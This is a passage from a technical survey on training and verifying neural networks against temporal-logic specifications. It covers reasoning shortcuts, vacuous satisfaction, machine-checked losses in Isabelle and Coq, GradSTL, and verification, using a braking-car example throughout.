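Most of the reported loss of 0.0263 could come from smoothing. The loss function replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp, using a smoothing parameter γ of 0.005, so "always" has a loss of 0.005 × ln(101), or about 0.023, even if all 100 points are far outside the disc. The rest could come from several points near the edge of the disc or from a single point about 0.02 inside it. Only an exact evaluation of the formula on the finished path can show which.

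### Constraints built into the network

A layer at the end of a network can enforce a formula instead of encouraging it. Chevallier and colleagues' GradSTL paper describes a 2023 method by Liu, Xiao and Belta that uses such a layer, BarrierNet, to modify a controller's output so that it always satisfies an STL formula. The method does not support "until" and works only for tasks that involve reaching or avoiding circular regions.

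For the braking rule, a layer could run the two-state automaton and force the car to brake before the end of the drive whenever braking is owed. The formula would then be true of the perceived atoms on every input, but whether the car brakes for real pedestrians would still depend on perception. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in 5% of drives, the automaton stays in "nothing owed" on those drives and the layer doesn't force the car to brake.

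Some perception errors do not invalidate the guarantee. Detecting a pedestrian who isn't there only makes the rule stricter, so a car that obeys the rule with extra pedestrians also obeys it without them. The guarantee holds in the real scene if the perception module never misses a pedestrian and never reports braking that did not happen. An engineer can make missed pedestrians rarer by lowering the detection threshold, but the car will then make some unnecessary stops.

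The guarantee is much weaker if the layer changes the perceived atoms, as the layer in T-ILR does, instead of the car's actions. If a video shows a pedestrian and a car that never brakes, such a layer has to report braking or remove the pedestrian from its output. This can correct perception errors in videos that do obey the rule, but in a monitor it would hide the violations the monitor is supposed to find.

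### Reasoning shortcuts

A network takes a reasoning shortcut if it gets the labels right with the wrong atoms. In the formal definition from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), the network fits the labels in the dataset as well as any network of its kind could, but its distribution over the atoms differs from the true one.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Both lead to the same decision, so a network can report a red light when it sees a pedestrian and still stop correctly. A temporal version of the rule, with p for "pedestrian", r for "red light" and b for "the car brakes", is

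G((p ∨ r) → F b)

Suppose the network swaps p and r in a three-frame video:

| Atom | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, true value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r, true value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p, according to the network | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r, according to the network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p ∨ r, in both cases | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The verdict depends only on b and the last row, so the swap leaves the label unchanged for this video and every other.

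Swapping is one of many shortcuts here. A frame has four possible combinations of p and r. If neither is true, the network must output neither. For each of the other three combinations, it can output p, r or both. If b is correct, this gives 3³ = 27 mappings from scenes to atoms, all consistent with every possible label, but only one is right. If the training videos never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can output anything for that combination, and the number rises to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

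These errors become visible when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues describe a second task in which a vehicle may proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would let the vehicle drive towards the pedestrians, even though it made no mistakes on the first task.

Biased data can cause shortcuts even when the rule treats the atoms differently. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use an addition task with only four kinds of training example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With digits from 0 to 4, three mappings fit all four sums. One of the two wrong mappings maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3.

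More training does not remove a shortcut, because a shortcut already has the best possible loss. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* states that standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for escaping one. According to Marconato and colleagues, changing the neurosymbolic architecture is not enough to avoid shortcuts either. Whether shortcuts occur depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss.

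### Finding and removing shortcuts

An engineer can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) uses a solver to list every mapping from network outputs to concepts that satisfies the constraints. For example, if the only constraint is that two digits between 0 and 3 add up to 3, a mapping that swaps 0 with 3 and 1 with 2 still satisfies it. A second algorithm then adds constraints to eliminate the shortcuts.

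A satisfiability checker can test whether an LTLf formula distinguishes two atoms. It searches for a trace on which the formula and a copy with the two atoms swapped have different truth values. If no such trace exists, the atoms are indistinguishable and the swap is a shortcut. This check finds only the shortcuts that are possible with unlimited data, and a small training set may allow more.

Labels for further rules can also help, which Marconato and colleagues list as multi-task learning. In the red-light example, suppose each video also has a label for F p, "a pedestrian appears at some point". The network must then get p right, but whenever a pedestrian is present it can still report either a red light or no red light. With enough varied videos, these labels leave 4 of the 27 translations. Adding labels for F r leaves only the correct one.

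Another remedy is to label a few images directly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototypes, which are labelled examples of each concept. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* gives the example of a network that reads every pair of digits with the sum 10 as 8 and 2. One labelled image per digit is enough to rule this out if the network recognises other images of the same digit as similar. Recognising this similarity is probably harder for images of pedestrians, who can be distant, half-hidden or in the dark.

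Takemura and Inoue encode the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to exactly one atom, and report that this significantly reduces shortcuts compared with earlier methods based on soft probabilities. But their rules for the biased addition task contain extra information. The rule for the sum 5 requires the first digit to be 2 and the second to be 3, whereas ordinary addition would also accept 3 and 2. This extra information is enough to exclude the wrong mappings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the matrix.

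If an engineer cannot remove a shortcut, an ensemble of networks can at least show that the atoms are ambiguous, as Marconato and colleagues describe. If some networks in the ensemble detect a pedestrian and others a red light in the same image, their disagreement shows that the labels do not determine which is correct. The researchers consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that need few additional annotations.

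### Vacuous satisfaction

A formula is vacuously satisfied when it is true only because its condition never occurs. For example, G(a → F b) can require that whenever a pedestrian is detected (a), the car eventually responds (b). If no pedestrian is ever detected, the formula is true whatever the car does. A network trained with a penalty for violating the formula can therefore learn to satisfy it by never detecting a pedestrian.

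Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that receives no labels for the digit 6, only a rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. The network can satisfy the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and it then learns nothing about what a 6 looks like.

Training on sequence labels gives some protection against a network that satisfies the rule only because it never detects pedestrians. A video labelled 0 breaks the rule, so it must contain a pedestrian for whom the car never brakes, and such a network would wrongly classify it as satisfying the rule. The protection disappears if all the training videos obey the rule.

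Vacuous satisfaction can also distort test results. Suppose 100 test drives each include one pedestrian, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 30 of them. The car relies on the same detector, so it does not brake in those 30 drives, and it brakes in 63 of the other 70. The rule actually holds in 63 drives, but evaluating it on the network's own atoms gives 93, because the 30 drives with a missed pedestrian count as satisfying it.

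To check for vacuous satisfaction, an engineer can replace F b by "false", which turns the formula into G ¬a. If G ¬a is also true, no braking was required. In the running example, worlds without a pedestrian contribute 0.144 of the formula's probability of 0.814. Given that at least one pedestrian appears, the probability of satisfaction is (0.814 − 0.144)/(1 − 0.144), or about 0.78. This figure excludes vacuous cases but still depends on the detector, so the engineer also needs videos in which a person has labelled the pedestrians.

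### True formulas and unintended behaviour

Behaviour that the engineer did not want can also satisfy a formula, even when the formula's atoms are correct. In one experiment by Chevallier and colleagues, an optimiser adjusted the points of a path directly, without a network. The formula required the path to avoid a disc. Without a speed limit, the path crossed the disc in a single time step, and the formula was still true because none of the points lay inside the disc.

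The researchers added limits on speed and acceleration, and the path then curved widely around the disc. The speed limit was 0.15 per step and the disc was 0.2 wide, so the path could no longer jump across the centre. This limit alone would still allow a step to cut up to 0.034 into the disc. A rule about sampled points guarantees nothing about the path between them unless the engineer also limits how far the path can move between samples.

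In another experiment, the path had to make two loops by visiting four points in a fixed order. The exact formula needed four nested "eventually" operators. The researchers also tried a faster formula that fixed the order only within each pair of points. When the optimiser adjusted individual points and speeds, the faster formula led to unintended paths that satisfied it without making the two loops. The exact formula produced the loops but took over 70 times as long per iteration.

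When a neural network controlled a model of smooth movement, the formula that needed less computation consistently produced both loops. The movement model therefore supplied part of the behaviour that the formula did not specify, and a different model might not.

### Machine-checked losses

A mistake in the program that computes the loss can make a network learn a different rule from the one specified. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier and Whyte (2022) found several discrepancies in an earlier robotics project by Innes and Ramamoorthy. The project's paper and code defined "not equal" differently, and the code had no loss for "until", although the paper gave one. The project's paper also used finite traces without discussing how they change the logic.

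Chevallier and Whyte avoided such errors by defining LTLf and its loss in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The method has four steps:

1. They define when each formula is true on a finite trace.
2. They define a loss with a smoothed maximum for "and" and a smoothed minimum for "or", and prove that it approaches 0 as γ approaches 0 exactly when the formula is true.
3. They define the derivative of the loss and prove it correct for every positive γ.
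4. Isabelle translates the definitions into a program, which PyTorch, a deep learning library, calls for the loss and its gradient.

The 2025 version by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues does the same for arrays that hold many sequences, and is at least ten times faster. In both versions, "until" means weak until, so an engineer who assumes the usual meaning would train with the wrong rule despite the proof.

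The proof that the loss agrees with the formula holds only in the limit as γ approaches 0, but training needs a positive γ. The researchers used 0.005, the lowest value that gave stable results. At this value, log-sum-exp still has an error that grows with sequence length. If an atom misses its threshold by 0.02 in each of 100 frames, "eventually" is false but has a loss of about −0.003.

The theorems also concern real numbers, while a computer uses rounded numbers with a limited range. The researchers proved that a second formula for the smoothed maximum equals the first, and used it to reduce overflow. As printed, the second formula still overflows in standard double precision when two values differ by more than about 3.5 at γ = 0.005. The proof also doesn't cover the code that turns a path into distances and speeds.

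### GradSTL, nested windows and irregular sampling

GradSTL applies the same method to signal temporal logic (STL), including "until" and nested operators. It also handles signals with irregular gaps between samples. Earlier libraries for training with STL assume equal gaps, so a two-second bound always covers the same number of samples.

GradSTL keeps track of time by moving each operator's window. Whenever it advances to the next sample, it subtracts the elapsed time from both ends of the window. If the window contains 0, the current sample counts. An example by Chevallier and colleagues evaluates F[5,10](v > 20), "v exceeds 20 at some point between 5 and 10 seconds from now":

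| Time of sample | v | Window | Does the sample count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.6 | [5, 10] | No |
| 2.3 | 1.9 | [2.7, 7.7] | No |
| 3.9 | 12.0 | [1.1, 6.1] | No |
| 7.7 | 15.3 | [−2.7, 2.3] | Yes, but v is too low |
| 9.1 | 14.2 | [−4.1, 0.9] | Yes, but v is too low |
| 11.4 | 28.2 | Already closed | No |

The formula is false because v exceeds 20 only after the window has closed. When operators are nested, each inner operator starts with a new window. In G(a → F[0,2] b), a new two-second window starts at every sample where the program checks the implication.

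GradSTL proves that its derivative is correct and that, as γ approaches 0, a positive limit means the formula is true and a negative limit means it is false. These theorems do not establish that the value is the usual margin of satisfaction. The published definition of "always" includes the start of the window in the calculation, which can change the value. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.3 m/s should give a robustness of −0.3. If the violation occurs 0.1 seconds after the window opens, GradSTL's unsmoothed value is −0.1, and if it occurs exactly when the window opens, the value is 0. Neither value contradicts the theorem, which does not specify what 0 means, but training could do little to correct the violation.

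The paper gives the running time as proportional to the number of samples times the size of the formula, but the accompanying argument shows only that the calculation ends. As written, the method re-evaluates an inner operator at every step of the outer one, so nested operators can take much longer. The same researchers give an upper limit of t⁴ evaluations for four nested "eventually" operators on a trace of t steps in their paper on LTLf.

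In the case study, researchers plan a 50-second route for a medical robot. The robot must fetch medicine, spend five seconds at the cabinet and five at the bedside, and return to its dock without speeding or touching the furniture. The researchers report that the route satisfied the formula after 500 rounds of optimisation. As in the experiment with the disc, the optimiser adjusted the route directly, so the study does not show that a network would produce safe routes in other rooms.

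### Proofs about differentiable logics

In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked the logics themselves using the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq. They call a logic sound if every formula with the value for "true" is true and every formula with the value for "false" is false. They also examined shadow-lifting, the property that when all parts of an "and" have the same value, improving any one of them improves the result.

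| Logic | Sound | Repeating a part of "and" changes nothing | Grouping within "and" does not matter | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | No | No | Yes | No |
| Product | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | Yes, without negation | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL-based | Yes, without negation | Yes | No | Yes |

Łukasiewicz logic is unsound because the truth values of false statements can add up to 1, which means completely true. With the researchers' definition of comparisons, "3 ≤ 1" and "6 ≤ 2" each have the value 0.5, so "3 ≤ 1 or 6 ≤ 2" has the value 1 although both parts are false. No logic has "yes" in all of the last three columns, and an earlier theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas shows that none can.

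The later work by Affeldt and colleagues (2026) uses dependent types, so the proof checker rejects badly formed formulas, such as a lookup beyond the end of a vector. It also adds rules for deriving one formula from another in DL2 and in a limiting version of the STL-based logic, and proves these rules sound. In that limiting version, "and" becomes the exact minimum and shadow-lifting is lost. The proofs do not cover "always" or "until", because none of the formalised logics has temporal operators. Like the Isabelle proofs, these proofs concern the logic and its loss, not the weights of any trained network.

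### Verifying a trained sequence network

To show that a trained network has a property, an engineer must verify the network itself for every input in a chosen set. Affeldt and colleagues name three common methods. SMT solvers search for an input that breaks the property. Abstract interpretation computes ranges that contain all possible outputs, and branch-and-bound methods split the problem into smaller cases when a single calculation is inconclusive. Chevallier and Whyte noted in 2022 that verification with SMT solvers typically covered simple propositional constraints.

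Once a verifier has ranges for the atoms, the braking formula adds little difficulty. Suppose a verifier proves that changing each pixel of the running example by at most ε changes no score by more than 0.1. The probability of G(a → F b) rises with every b and falls with every a, so its lowest value within these ranges is 0.674, at a = (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and b = (0, 0.2, 0.6). This one calculation gives a lower bound for infinitely many videos. The true minimum may be higher, because there may be no single video that produces all six extreme scores.

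Ranges are less informative when an atom appears both with and without negation. If the score for a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the verifier cannot determine whether a is true. It also cannot use ranges alone to confirm "a or not a", which is always true. It would have to check the cases where a is true and where a is false separately, and the number of cases can double with each uncertain atom.

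Proving the ranges is the hard part. Many networks consist of units that are either active or inactive, and an exact proof may have to consider both possibilities for each unit. If a network with 1,000 such units processes each frame of a 30-frame clip separately, the verifier has to solve 30 problems of 1,000 units each. If the network combines the frames, the verifier may have to solve one problem of 30,000 units.

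When a verifier computes ranges for the values in a recurrent network, errors in those ranges carry over from frame to frame. If each step makes the range another 10% too wide and later steps preserve the excess, the range is about 17 times too wide after 30 steps. The verifier may then fail to prove a property that the network has.

Software can at least ensure that the engineer trains and verifies a network against the same property. Affeldt and colleagues describe Vehicle, a language that translates one specification into both a training loss and the input for a verifier. CAISAR connects a specification language to many verifiers but does not support training with the property. To express the braking rule in the logics that Affeldt and colleagues formalise, an engineer would have to write it out frame by frame for a fixed clip length.

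Even a complete proof of this kind would be about the network's own atoms. Marconato and colleagues warn that incorrect symbol grounding undermines the verification of rules such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". A network that never detects pedestrians would pass, because the formula would be vacuously true. The engineer cannot avoid this by writing the rule over pixels, since no known formula over pixels defines a pedestrian.

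A proof also holds only for the inputs it covers. A proof for all videos close to one recording doesn't cover a pedestrian who approaches from the other side. If the network drives the car, its decisions affect what the camera records next. To prove that the car obeys the braking rule on the road, the engineer would therefore need a model of the car, the pedestrians and the camera as well as the network, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.
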